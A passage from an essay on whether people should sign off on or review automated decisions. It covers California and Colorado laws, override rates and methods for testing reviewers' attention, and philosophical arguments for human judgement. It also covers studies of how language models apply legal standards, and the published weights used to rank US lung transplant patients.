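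The rules on proof make this gap less serious. Once someone shows that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must show either that it did not primarily rely on the output or that it met the law's requirements. An employer that wants to avoid arguing about what "primarily" means can corroborate every such decision and send the notice. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, but the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, who enforce the law, can also seek punitive damages and legal fees in court.

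A larger weakness is that the reviewer can corroborate the output with the data that produced it, rather than with personnel files, work samples or witness interviews. If a faulty clock recorded the worker as late six times, those records will match the software's conclusion. Checking them would reveal an arithmetic mistake but not the clock's fault.

SB 947 also gives the reviewer more power over facts than over values. Suppose the clock was right, and the worker was late because the bus company cancelled her route. A reviewer might accept every figure and still think dismissal too harsh. The law doesn't forbid the employer from dismissing her anyway, unless the omission of the cancelled route makes the output "incomplete". The employer's own policy might let the reviewer stop the dismissal, but SB 947 doesn't require such a policy.

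SB 947 also does not require the reviewer to have any training or spend a minimum amount of time. California's separate privacy regulations are stricter about who counts as a reviewer. According to *Automated Decisions: State Requirements And Federal Challenges* (2026), an article on the legal directory Legal 500, the reviewer must be able to understand and assess the output, must consider other relevant facts, and must be free to reach a different result. Companies that already use automated systems for significant decisions, including employment decisions, must comply from January 2027. SB 947 leaves these regulations in force.

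### Colorado's presumption

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to technology that organisations use to "materially influence" a consequential decision, for example about a job. Mondaq's *Colorado's Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026) explains that, to meet this test, the technology's output must be more than a minimal factor in the decision and must also influence the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. The bill gives people an explanation and a review on request after an adverse decision, but does not require sign-off.

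It is hard to prove from outside that a score influenced someone, so the rules that the state's Department of Law adopted on 19 November 2026 reverse the burden of proof. If the software produces a score, rank, classification or recommendation about a person, and the employer reviews it before or during the decision-making process, the rules presume that it materially influenced the decision (adopted text quoted in Staney, 2026, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a recruitment newsletter).

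The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided, including that she independently analysed substantial information other than the output, and that she had the authority, the expertise and the time reasonably necessary to conduct her own review. In one example from the rules, a hiring manager interviews each candidate, looks at their work samples and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies because she saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. The employer can't rebut it if the manager hires the first name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

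These conditions closely resemble the EDPS's, but an employer that meets them here rebuts the presumption and shows that the law's duties don't apply, so a rejected candidate loses her right to an explanation and a review. That is reasonable if the score made no difference, but even a careful reviewer can be influenced. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, recruiters and bankers often rejected the AI's advice, and it still shifted their decisions on average. Evidence that a manager interviewed everyone shows that she had other grounds for her choice, but the score may still have influenced it.

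Where the duties apply, the later review must be more independent than ordinary sign-off. The reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, according to Duane Morris' *Colorado's Proposed Rules Require Meaningful Human Review And Reconsideration Of Employment Decisions* (2026). The adopted rules, as Staney quotes them, add that AI "may not assist" in the review and that the employer must finish it within 45 days.

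But a company has to offer this review only as far as it is commercially reasonable. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) lists the relevant factors, including the potential harm, the cost and whether qualified staff are available. A company that refuses must justify its refusal with specific evidence. A debt collector with nobody trained to assess hardship might have valid grounds to refuse, although its customers may need the review most.

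The Act probably wouldn't apply to a public benefits agency. Its list of covered fields includes public benefits, but Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports a letter from the Department of Law stating that the Act doesn't apply to state and local governments. The department encourages them to comply voluntarily.

Enforcement is on hold too. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging the law in federal court. According to the Legal 500 article, an order of 27 April 2026 bars Colorado's attorney general from acting on any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The order doesn't invalidate the law, but only the attorney general can enforce it. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) notes that xAI had 28 days after the rules' adoption to file its request, but might not file one. The rules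 were still not final in early December because they become final only 20 days after publication.

### What an override rate can't show

Colorado's rules also let an employer cite a decision that departed from the software's output as evidence of independent review. Conversely, a low override rate can make people suspect that officials aren't reviewing anything. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS thinks this raises questions about whether the officers' judgement was genuine, but accepts that it may reflect trust in the tool.

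The agreement rate alone can't establish whether sign-offs count. Suppose three benefits offices each review 10,000 software recommendations and override 400, so each agrees with the software 96% of the time. Assume for now that every case has a right answer.

| | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones overridden | Right ones overridden | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A finds every error | 400 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
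| Office B finds only obvious errors | 2,000 | 400 | 0 | 1,600 |
| Office C overrides at random | 500 | 20 | 380 | 860 |

An auditor who saw only the 4% override rate couldn't tell these offices apart. She would also need to find out how often the software was wrong, for example by having someone reassess a random sample of files without seeing either the recommendation or the official's decision. Even careful review can produce an override rate of zero. If every request in a pile is late and has a legible postmark, a conscientious official will approve every refusal.

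A minimum override rate would make things worse, because Office C could reach a target of 10% by overriding more files at random. The Colorado rule creates a milder version of the same incentive, because a company could overrule the software in a few unimportant cases to improve its records. Those cases would not prove much, since the company would still need evidence of time, expertise and independent analysis.

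### Making agreement informative

If an official sees the recommendation before deciding and agrees with it, the agency can't tell what she would have decided alone. The agency can hide the recommendation until she has recorded her own answer. The EDPS reports that some radiology departments encourage clinicians to work this way, and it suggests the method for decisions that aren't urgent.

The agency would still have to interpret the results with care, because if the software and the official each choose "recover" in 80% of files, they will agree 68% of the time even if their answers are unrelated (0.8² + 0.2²). Her changes of mind are more revealing. Suppose her first answer differs from the software's in 200 files, and she switches to the software's answer in 180 of them. The agency can ask what changed her mind in those 180. She may have overlooked a savings account that the software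 found. If she learned nothing new except the recommendation, she probably deferred to it.

This method loses much of the time the software was supposed to save, because the official has to read the whole file every time. An agency could use it for hardship decisions and leave the deadline checks as they are. Or the agency could use it on only a random tenth of the hardship files, provided officials can't predict which ones.

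The agency could also require reviewers to give reasons. The EDPS mentions that operators may have to explain why they reject an output. If accepting one needs no explanation, an official with 40 files a day has a good reason to accept it. The agency could instead ask for one sentence that cites a fact from the original documents, whether the official accepts or rejects the output. An example is "her rent takes 60% of her income, but she has €9,000 in savings". The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Earlier research found that people are less prone to automation bias when they have to answer for their decisions. However, an official could paste the same sentence into every file or have a language model write it.

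Airports test attention more directly. Under a method called Threat Image Projection, software occasionally inserts a fictional weapon into the X-ray images that screeners check, then shows them whether they caught it. The EDPS believes this keeps operators alert when real threats are rare. A benefits agency could plant 50 fictional files a year, each containing a known software mistake, such as a savings account counted twice. An official who approves everything will miss all of them. If she catches 45, her true detection rate is probably between about 79% and 96%, which is precise enough to be useful.

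Planted files work only if the agency knows the right answer, so they can test whether an official notices the second savings account but not whether she is right about undue hardship. For contested questions, the agency could show her the same disguised file twice, several months apart, with a recommendation to waive the first time and to recover the second. If she agrees with both, the recommendation may well have determined her answer. One such file proves little, because people change their minds for other reasons, but a pattern over 30 files would be hard to explain that way.

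Training can also include deliberate mistakes. The EDPS cites research showing that people are less prone to automation bias if they have seen the system fail during training. That research comes from process control, where an operator can eventually find out what was wrong with the machine. It gives some reason to expect that such training would help officials spot bad income data, but less reason to expect that it would make them more independent about values.

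The agency could also have two officials read the same file. If they read it in sequence, the second sees the first's decision and may defer to it, much as the first may have deferred to the software. If they read it in parallel, neither sees the other's decision, so the result is more informative. Parallel reading doubles the work, though, so the agency might reserve it for a sample of files.

The EDPS also recommends regular external audits of how much reviewers depend on the system, whether they have enough time, and whether their workplace encourages them to challenge it. But it cites a study suggesting that such safeguards may fail if the organisation's norms are biased. For example, if a manager has taught two officials that claimants with cars are never in hardship, both will refuse to waive the debt even if they read the file independently.

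## Why should a person decide if a machine would decide as well?

Suppose the agency has its officials and its software decide the same 1,000 old waiver files, and a panel that doesn't know which decisions came from the software finds the two sets equally good. The agency could then no longer defend sign-off by claiming that officials decide better, but many people would still want an official to decide.

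Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that computers should not do certain tasks even if they can. He thought that the work of judges and psychiatrists, for example, requires an understanding of human concerns that comes only from living a human life. The philosopher James Moor argued in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979) that we should judge a computer's competence by its record, as we would a person's. He made an exception for decisions about our basic goals and values, which he thought people should keep for themselves.

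Weizenbaum and Moor would probably disagree about the claimant's car. Whether the agency should take hardship into account at all is a question of basic values, but deciding whether losing a car is undue hardship for someone who works nights may only require applying those values. If so, Moor could leave that decision to software with a good record. Weizenbaum could reply that nobody can apply a standard of hardship without knowing what hardship is like.

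### What one person owes another

The argument from dignity applies even if the machine is right. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that someone who faces life in prison, or who loses cover for a life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from a person who understands what it means for their life. She draws on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of "recognition respect", the respect people deserve simply because they are moral agents. Showing this respect requires somebody to endorse the judgement for this particular person and bear its moral weight. Susienka thinks AI can't do this because it lacks self-consciousness and doesn't share human vulnerability. If every court used the same AI, it would treat all defendants alike, but no judge would have recognised any of them as an equal.

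The law professor Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, doubts that people show more respect than machines do. In a mass system such as welfare, an official may judge the claimant in a hurry, take a dislike to her, or make her discuss her failings with a powerful stranger. Software can at least spare her that, and Huq suggests that an automated interface might reduce the stigma of claiming benefits. (Susienka cites him as an advocate of a right to a human decision, but his article argues against one.)

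Susienka could answer that a contemptuous official fails in a duty, whereas software can't have that duty. This explains why we would blame the official, but a claimant might still reasonably prefer the software.

Even if Susienka is right, routine sign-off may not provide what she wants. She doubts that a power to override is enough, because officials face pressure to conform and are distant from the people affected. An official who approves 40 letters a day has hardly borne the weight of 40 decisions. Her argument supports having a person make and communicate a few grave decisions, perhaps including one that would cause the claimant to lose her flat, but it gives the agency little reason to have someone approve the refusal on day 34.

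She also thinks that handing over such decisions harms the people who used to make them. Citizens who no longer take part in hard judgements may lose the ability to make them and their sense of responsibility for their society. This could be a loss, but it would be odd to make every claimant wait longer so that officials can practise moral judgement. The agency could instead give officials a regular share of the files to decide.

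### The case that no rule foresaw

Another argument is that each person's case should be decided on its own merits. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist, has argued that human judgement serves individual justice, since a person can notice that a case differs in a way the rule doesn't account for. For example, a claimant might have reported her job late because she spent six weeks at her son's hospital bedside. Software that uses only dates and incomes would treat her like everyone else who reported late.

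*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes three factors for deciding whether a data-driven rule treats people acceptably: individualisation, uncertainty and harm. By these factors, the agency should worry most about the mother if the software does not account for her circumstances, its answer is uncertain, and she would lose her flat. Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that automated decisions often rely too much on quantifiable data and leave out qualitative data, which changes the nature of the decision.

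Susienka goes further, claiming that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability, which seems too strong. A doctor who knows that 95% of patients with certain symptoms recover knows something useful about the next patient. The better objection is that the statistic may leave out the fact that matters, such as the hospital stay.

People generalise too, though. An official who has read a hundred excuses for late reporting will think of them when she opens the next file. Huq rejects the assumption that machines use only evidence about populations while people always have evidence about the individual. His argument has become stronger since 2020, because a language model can now process the mother's letter about the hospital.

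The remaining difference is in legal power. An official with discretion may set the usual practice aside when it fits a case badly. The agency could give software the same power, but the software would then make unapproved exceptions to the agency's values. If the software may not make exceptions, it has to refer the mother's case to someone who can.

### Someone to answer for the decision

If the agency wrongly takes €1,800 from the claimant, she may want someone to explain the decision, apologise and perhaps lose their job. Software can't do any of this in the sense she cares about. Sign-off seems to solve the problem by putting an official's name on each letter.

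But the official may have had very little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this situation. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest person may absorb the blame and protect the system and the organisation behind it. Karen Yeung, in a 2019 report for the Council of Europe that Susienka quotes, describes such people as "largely totemic humans whose central role becomes soaking up fault".

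For example, the agency's managers might buy software that counts some savings accounts twice and give one official nine minutes per file to check its output. When newspapers report that a woman lost her flat as a result, the managers can point out that the official approved the demand, even though they made the official's mistake likely.

An organisation may therefore want a human in the process for its own protection. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare vague claims about a "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how much they do for the environment. They cite an argument that the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, gave companies an incentive to describe their systems this way because it excluded systems in which a human played a role.

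So the argument from responsibility supports sign-off only where the official has enough time, information and authority to control the result. Otherwise, responsibility belongs mainly to whoever chose the software and set the workload. A named senior manager who had to answer publicly for all 10,000 decisions would be a better target for the claimant's complaint than the official who spent nine minutes on her file.

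### Who may settle a contested question?

When informed people disagree about whether the claimant should have to sell her car, someone's view has to prevail. Supporters of the argument from legitimacy think it should be the view of a person others can question, overrule or remove. The law professor Eric Posner made this argument about close cases in an April 2026 lecture, saying "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it," according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

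Good legal writing isn't enough for legitimacy either. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) calls legal interpretation by language models in its current form "an attractive facade with nothing behind it". The models' proponents haven't explained what, beyond the words themselves, would make the output a legitimate act of interpretation. Posner also warns that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its answer. He thinks human judges' published reasons also differ from how they actually decide, so the difference is smaller than it looks. But a court can at least question an official under oath about what she read and why she refused.

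Susienka draws a related argument from Norman Spaulding, who claims that in a free society any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether people should follow it. An official who has made 200 claimants sell their cars may start to think the rule is cruel and tell her manager. If software applied the rule, perhaps nobody at the agency would have to think about it. Huq accepts that leaving the law's aims partly open can help it develop, but he points out that a political system can create other opportunities to revise the law. The agency could publish the number of forced car sales, for instance, and hold a hearing on the rule every year.

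Treating the official as the legitimate decision-maker is also a problem, because nobody elected her and the claimant can't vote her out. Her authority comes from legislators and ministers, who could also authorise software if they were willing to settle the values beforehand. The argument from legitimacy is therefore strongest when they have left a question of values open, as they did by using the word "undue".

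### The case for a better machine

Huq considers four possible grounds for a right to a human decision and rejects them all as a general justification. The first is accuracy, but he thinks the evidence often favours machines on tasks that both people and machines can do. If a machine makes biased mistakes, returning the work to people who make more mistakes won't necessarily remove the bias.

The second is the claimant's interest in taking part and giving reasons. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. A conscientious person investigated and found the error. Huq doesn't deny the injustice, but he warns against designing a system around one such case. Adding human review to every decision might do more harm than good, a possibility he calls "undue process". He is also not persuaded by the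 hope that an official might show mercy, because nobody has a right to mercy.

Third, Huq considers whether the state owes people reasons and individual decisions as such, and finds that neither justifies a general right to a human decision. The fourth ground concerns wider effects. Human decisions slow the state down, which may be good when it uses force. The agency's software might make it cheap to pursue thousands of small debts that officials would have left alone. But Huq thinks an individual right is a clumsy way to restrain the state, because it depends on scattered individuals choosing to use it.

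Huq also points out that people design and train every such system, so every decision involves humans. A right to a human decision must therefore mean that someone acts after the machine has assessed the particular person. He asks why that timing should matter so much. Defenders of individual justice can fairly answer that the engineers couldn't have known about the hospital stay.

Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a human one. He uses "calibrated" more loosely than statisticians do, to mean roughly that the system doesn't rely on flawed training data and meets common standards of performance. The claimant could demand that the agency fix software that mishandles irregular wages, which would help everyone with such wages, including those who never complained.

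Delay is another argument against universal sign-off. If the agency has one official, who spends 20 minutes on each file and gets through 4,500 a year, 5,500 of the year's 10,000 files will be left at the end of December. The last claimant in the queue will wait nearly 15 months more. If the agency collects €100 a month in the meantime, she will have repaid most of her €1,800 before anyone decides whether she should have to repay it. Suspending collection would prevent most of this harm, though she might still worry about the debt for over a year.

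Human decisions also depend on who handles the case. *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments* (2024) examined 112,312 civil cases in US federal trial courts, which assign cases to judges at random, and linked the outcomes to the judges' idiosyncrasies. A claimant whose debt stands because the stricter of two officials handled her case might not feel recognized by the decision.

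However, although Huq lists welfare among the fields where machines could plausibly decide, he considers them unsuitable for decisions with "ethical or normative components". His article therefore supports letting software estimate the claimant's income, but not letting it decide whether her hardship is undue. He presents this as a limit of the technology, and he was writing about tools that make predictions from past data. Language models now routinely answer ethical questions, so understanding how they judge has become more important.

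### How do language models judge?

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o with an experiment that other researchers had already run on 31 US federal judges. The task was to decide a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. Its four versions varied in whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy didn't. Law students had behaved the same way, while the judges had responded to sympathy rather than precedent. Posner and Saran tried to make the model behave more like the judges by changing its instructions, without success.

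In his lecture, Posner also described a later experiment on a complicated question of which jurisdiction's law applied. According to the University of Chicago Law School, human judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes made legal or factual mistakes, while AI models applied the rules consistently and without error. Posner wasn't sure that this made the models better judges, noting that law students also apply the law rigidly and few people would want them to decide cases.

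Posner and Saran note that whether GPT-4o judged better or worse than the professionals depends on what one thinks judges are for. People who want judges to apply the law as written will prefer the model, while those who think judges should soften the law when it would be unjust will prefer the humans. With 31 judges and four versions, the human results also rest on fairly few decisions.

The experiment doesn't imply that a model would ignore the claimant's troubles, because sympathy was legally irrelevant in the war crimes appeal, while the waiver rule requires the decision-maker to consider hardship. A model that follows the law closely might therefore give her illness full weight. It might do worse if the rule was unjust and the right response was to bend it.

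The most direct recent evidence concerns the standard "reasonable", which, like "undue", requires a judgement about what ought to happen. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 500 people and 26 language models about 25 quantities, such as how many minutes a traffic stop should take. About half the people gave the reasonable amount, and the other half gave the ideal amount. Each model gave the reasonable amount 20 times for each question.

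The models' answers mostly stayed within the range of human answers but varied less, and the models occasionally treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. Their answers also tended to favour the government and corporations, and to resemble those of people who were white, male, older and more educated. A benefits agency is part of the government, so a similar bias could hurt claimants. Patel and colleagues consider these results preliminary. They gave the models very little context and asked for a number without reasoning, which is unlike deciding a case from a file.

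Models can also be persuasive without being right. In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, Americans rated ethical advice from GPT-4o slightly more moral and trustworthy than advice from The Ethicist, a column in the New York Times. Those ratings don't show that the advice was correct. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that models taking the exam for Poland's public procurement appeal board averaged 72% for factual correctness and less than 40% for legal reasoning. Judges who read the answers said such work "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Newer models may do better on the exam, but an official with nine minutes per file would still find it hard to tell sound reasoning from reasoning that only looks sound.

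### Why the average answer doesn't settle it

Even if a model matched average human opinion perfectly, in a dispute about values the agency would still have to explain why the average should prevail. Patel and colleagues give the example of a grocery store that has to clean up a spill within a reasonable time. Knowing how long most stores take is useful, but most stores might be too slow. In an earlier survey, Kevin Tobia found that people's idea of a reasonable amount fell between what they thought was average and what they thought was ideal, so people don't take "reasonable" to mean "usual".

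An average can also be a view that nobody holds. Suppose half of an informed panel thinks people who live on benefits should repay nothing, and the other half thinks they should repay 10% of their income. The average is 5%, which every member rejects. It might be a decent compromise, but someone would have to argue for that.

A preference isn't morally right just because most people hold it. The philosopher John Harris objected for this reason to using a survey of public preferences to decide whom self-driving cars should spare. Democracies let majorities settle contested questions, but voters can hear the arguments first and change their minds later. People can do neither when a model forecasts what they would say.

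If all agencies use the same model, they also apply the same standard of hardship. If 1,000 claimants had files like that of the woman who needs her car, and 55% of officials would grant a waiver in such a case, about 550 claimants would get one. A single model could give all 1,000 the same answer, which would be fairer in one respect because the outcome would no longer depend on who opened the file. But if the model's answer is "recover", about 550 people lose a waiver they would have had, and the agency has no dissenting decisions to show that another answer was possible.

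Buying models from several companies might not help much. Patel and colleagues cite research showing that different models give very similar answers to open-ended questions, perhaps partly because companies train them on overlapping data. Where models do differ, the buyer is choosing between values, perhaps without realising it. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner describes the choice of a legal model, at scale, as a choice among competing philosophies of contract. He recommends that practitioners disclose which model they use and check important advice against several systems.

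An agency could instruct its software to answer "waive" 55% of the time, but random variety would be pointless. Disagreement between officials is valuable because each can give reasons, which a court or manager can compare. If nobody compares the reasons, the 450 unlucky claimants gain very little from the disagreement.

### Whom do people want to decide?

In nine studies published in 2018, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people disliked machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the decisions had good outcomes. This was partly because they thought machines couldn't fully think or feel. They objected less when the machine only advised a person, or when it seemed more expert or more capable of feeling, but their dislike was hard to eliminate.

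People sometimes insist on human decisions even when the results are much worse. Huq gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which in 2018 stopped using an effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to human judgement and found far fewer defective pipes. Whether a pipe is defective is a factual question, so concern about machines making moral judgements can't fully explain the residents' objection. They might also have wanted control, or distrusted the people running the programme.

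Susienka cites a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some of their legislators with AI. She sees this as a sign of mistrust between people and wants societies to repair that mistrust, but she would still let people choose an AI judge. Someone whom officials have repeatedly treated with prejudice might well do so.

Huq thinks the demand for a human decision-maker may be little more than an aesthetic preference, and that our children may find automated decisions ordinary. Even so, if many claimants today want a person to decide, an agency has some reason to offer one. It has much less reason to impose one on claimants who would prefer a quick answer from software.

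### Sign-off or review on request?

The argument from individual justice may favour review on request. The mother whose son was in hospital knows why she reported her job late, but an official who signs off on her file may see only the dates. A review lets the mother explain. It doesn't help a claimant who doesn't realise that her reason matters, so the agency should at least tell her which facts the software used.

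If the reason for requiring a human decision is dignity, much depends on whether people can waive their claim to one. If they can, as Susienka's remarks about AI judges suggest, the agency can let software decide and provide a person for anyone who wants one. It must also prevent lasting harm while claimants wait for that person, because recognition does little for a claimant who has already lost her flat. If people can't waive the claim, a person has to decide every grave case from the start.

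Review on request is less suited to the argument from legitimacy, because claimants who receive an unjustified waiver won't complain, and neither will those who wrongly assume the answer must be correct. If the law leaves the meaning of "undue hardship" open, a person therefore needs to decide the cases people would disagree about, whether or not anyone asks for a review. Officials don't need to approve every file, since most people would agree about many of them.

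Review also takes much less staff time. If 600 claimants a year ask for a review and each takes 20 minutes, officials spend 200 hours, compared with about 3,300 for universal sign-off. However, Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* warns that individual appeals can increase errors. Its example is wealthy parents who persuade flawed human reviewers to raise low grades that their children deserved. The benefits agency could have the same problem if the claimants who ask are mainly those who can write a convincing letter. The article therefore argues that review should improve the whole system as well as individual decisions. For example, if officials reverse 30 of 40 refusals because the software ignored a hospital stay, the agency should look for the same mistake in the files of claimants who never asked for a review.

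## Should people settle the values before the system runs?

People could choose the thresholds, weights and exceptions once, in public, and software could apply them, so an agency wouldn't have to ask people to answer contested questions 10,000 times a year. For example, legislators might decide how much worse it is to blame a claimant wrongly than to excuse her wrongly. That would determine how sure the agency must be that she received the letter before blaming her. Officials would handle appeals and cases the rules don't fit.

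One argument for this approach is that sign-off can undo choices people have already made. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, distinguish the politicians or managers who choose an algorithm for its effects on society from the officials who make the final decision about each person. If nothing limits the officials' discretion, the people who chose the algorithm have no control over the results.

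Officials can still change outcomes substantially under a tight limit. Suppose they may change only 5% of the software's 10,000 answers, and all 500 changes are waivers in a town with 2,500 claimants. The town's waiver rate rises by 20 percentage points, although no legislator meant to favour it. Each official may have had a decent reason for each waiver without seeing the total.

This argument is about control and doesn't imply that the legislators' values are better. A claimant who thinks those values are too harsh may be glad that an official can quietly ignore them.

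### Justifying the system first

Green doubts that reviewers reliably catch software's mistakes and proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to publish a report explaining why it is suitable. Agencies could not use software for some purposes, such as facial recognition by the police, however accurate it was. For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the software is. Software could make most of the decisions only if they needed little discretion and it had passed rigorous, transparent tests.

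If the agency planned to have officials check the software, it would also need evidence that they can. Green suggests testing these checks first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with practitioners in a laboratory. The agency would adopt the software only if it improved people's decisions and they could do the checking expected of them. It would then keep monitoring the officials, for instance by looking for racial disparities in their overrides.

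The public or an elected body would have to approve the report. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology. Finnish authorities must also publish a decision before automating, but they make it themselves, whereas the Cambridge council can refuse a department's request.

Green wouldn't let software decide whether hardship is "undue", because he thinks applying a standard to an individual takes human discretion. Settling the values beforehand is partly an attempt to avoid this problem. If the legislature replaces "undue hardship" with a sum of money that every household must be able to keep, applying the rule takes much less discretion. The question is then how much the legislature loses by giving up the vaguer phrase.

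### Which decisions can be settled this way?

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, discusses a similar question for American government as a whole. He argues that expert agencies have become too complicated for courts, Congress and the public to follow. In his account, the law has responded with three "settlements" since 1887, each of which added procedures that made government even harder to understand. He hopes AI will allow a fourth, in which agencies stay capable and outsiders can see what they are doing.

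Caputo sorts administrative decisions into three types. The first is high-volume decisions with little discretion, such as whether someone's illness meets the definition of disability. Officials match facts to fairly definite criteria, and he expects AI to help a lot. The second is technical rules, such as limits on air pollution, which combine science with policy. AI could make their enormous records easier to follow. The third is trade-offs on which reasonable people disagree even when the science is clear, such as how to weigh drug safety against patients' access to new drugs. Caputo warns that if AI resolved these without human participation, the result could be "values laundering", in which a choice about values passes for a neutral calculation. He would have AI set out the options and who gains or loses from each, and have democratic institutions choose.

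Caputo classes benefits decisions as high-volume. That suits the refusal on day 34, but not the question of whether the claimant should have to sell her car. An agency that treated the whole waiver decision as matching facts to criteria would be doing what he warns against. His scheme works better for the waiver if the legislature first weighs the competing values and defines undue hardship, and the agency then applies that definition as a high-volume decision.

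The answer also has to stay settled once the system is running. If the agency's supplier updated its model and the share of claimants with cars who get a waiver fell from 55% to 30%, the agency would be applying a different rule, though nobody had voted to change it. Caputo proposes that an update which amounts to amending the rule should require a new legal process, and that agencies keep a dossier on each system's purpose, tests and versions. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. An audit could show that the waiver rate had changed, but not whether 55% or 30% was fairer.

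### How the United States ranks patients for donor lungs

American lung transplants are a working example. When donor lungs become available, a computer ranks the compatible patients by a score from 0 to 100, and the patient at the top gets the first offer. Doctors can decline an offer on the patient's behalf, but they don't decide the order.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the allocation rules, began by asking people what mattered to them. *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise* (Alcorn, 2020) reports the results of an exercise open to the transplant community. The network's lung committee also did the exercise and, according to an OPTN presentation (2021), gave a weight of 29% to survival on the waiting list, 13% to survival after a transplant, and 31% to being a child.

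Percentages like these are hard to argue about, so staff converted them into trade-offs. A meeting summary from the OPTN (2020) shows that the committee valued one day less of expected survival on the waiting list as much as being 47 nautical miles closer to the donor. For the community, the figure was 27.2. The community cared more about survival after the transplant, where an extra day was worth 29.5 miles to them and 16.9 to the committee. Under the policy then in force, it was worth 0.6 miles. (These rates apply to distances long enough for the lungs to travel by air.)

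The committee and the community therefore disagreed about how to weigh the same factors, and the final policy did not adopt either set of answers unchanged. The committee asked for computer models of several alternatives, including one that gave equal weight to survival before and after the transplant. When the score came into use in 2023, those two factors each made up 25% of it.

HRSA's *A Guide to Calculating the Lung Composite Allocation Score*, from the federal agency that oversees the network, lists the current weights and gives worked examples, including one for a 69-year-old who once donated an organ. The software rates the patient from 0 to 100% on each factor, multiplies each rating by the factor's weight, and adds up the results.

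| Factor | Patient | Rating | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 200 of the next 365 days | 13.69% | 23.6111 | 3.2324 |
| Survival after a transplant | 1,270 of 1,826 days | 69.55% | 23.6111 | 16.4215 |
| Blood type | B | 44.76% | 4.7222 | 2.1138 |
| Antibodies | Rule out 51% of donors | 9.51% | 4.7222 | 0.4491 |
| Height | 195 cm | 18.23% | 4.7222 | 0.8609 |
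| Under 18 when registered | No | 0% | 18.8889 | 0 |
| Earlier organ donor | Yes | 100% | 4.7222 | 4.7222 |
| Distance from donor | 260 nautical miles | 85.93% | 15.0000 | 12.8895 |
| **Total** | | | | **40.6894** |

The weights aren't the only value judgements here. If a patient can expect to live d days of the next year without a transplant, the urgency rating is:

(25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24

This curve gives most of its points to people who are about to die. With a straight line, the 69-year-old would get 10.7 points for urgency instead of 3.2. HRSA says the curve magnifies differences between the most urgent patients, who may not live to get another offer. Someone who looked only at the weights would miss this choice.

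Another of HRSA's examples is a 16-year-old who can expect to survive 347 days of the next year without a transplant. She gets only 0.17 points for urgency but 67.6 in total, because she is young and very hard to match. The people who will think the 69-year-old should come first can see exactly why the 16-year-old does, which they couldn't if a doctor had weighed the two cases privately.

People still judge exceptional cases. Miller's *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, the proposal put to public comment, included guidelines for a Lung Review Board alongside the weights. If a patient's doctors think the formula scores her wrongly, they can ask this board for an exception, and it approves a percentage of the points available. Suppose it approves 60% of the points for urgency. She would have received 15 points under the 2023 weights but gets about 14.2 now, because exceptions shrink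 in proportion to the weights, according to HRSA's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect*. So the board can judge how urgent her case is, but not how much urgency should count against distance.

### Who may change the weights?

HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* explains that more lungs had been going to patients out of the official order since 2023. To simplify the logistics, the network's board raised the weight on distance from 10% to 15% in May 2026 and cut the other weights in proportion. The 69-year-old's points for everything except distance fell from about 29.4 to 27.8.

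The board used an emergency procedure, so the change took effect before the public could comment. The Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect Fair Lung Transplant Allocation* (2026) objects that the change also went against the unanimous view of the medical experts on the lung committee. Some commenters on HRSA's page said that patients in parts of the West already had to be sicker than others to get a transplant. The board was to vote again after comments closed in July.

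Publishing the weights let patients' groups see that five points had moved and demand them back, but it didn't let them stop the change. A board that sets values for everyone can also reset them in one meeting, so the rules for changing the weights matter as much as the weights. The change came about because people weren't following the official order, which shows that settling the values in public doesn't guarantee that anyone will apply them.

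### Software that may never reject anyone

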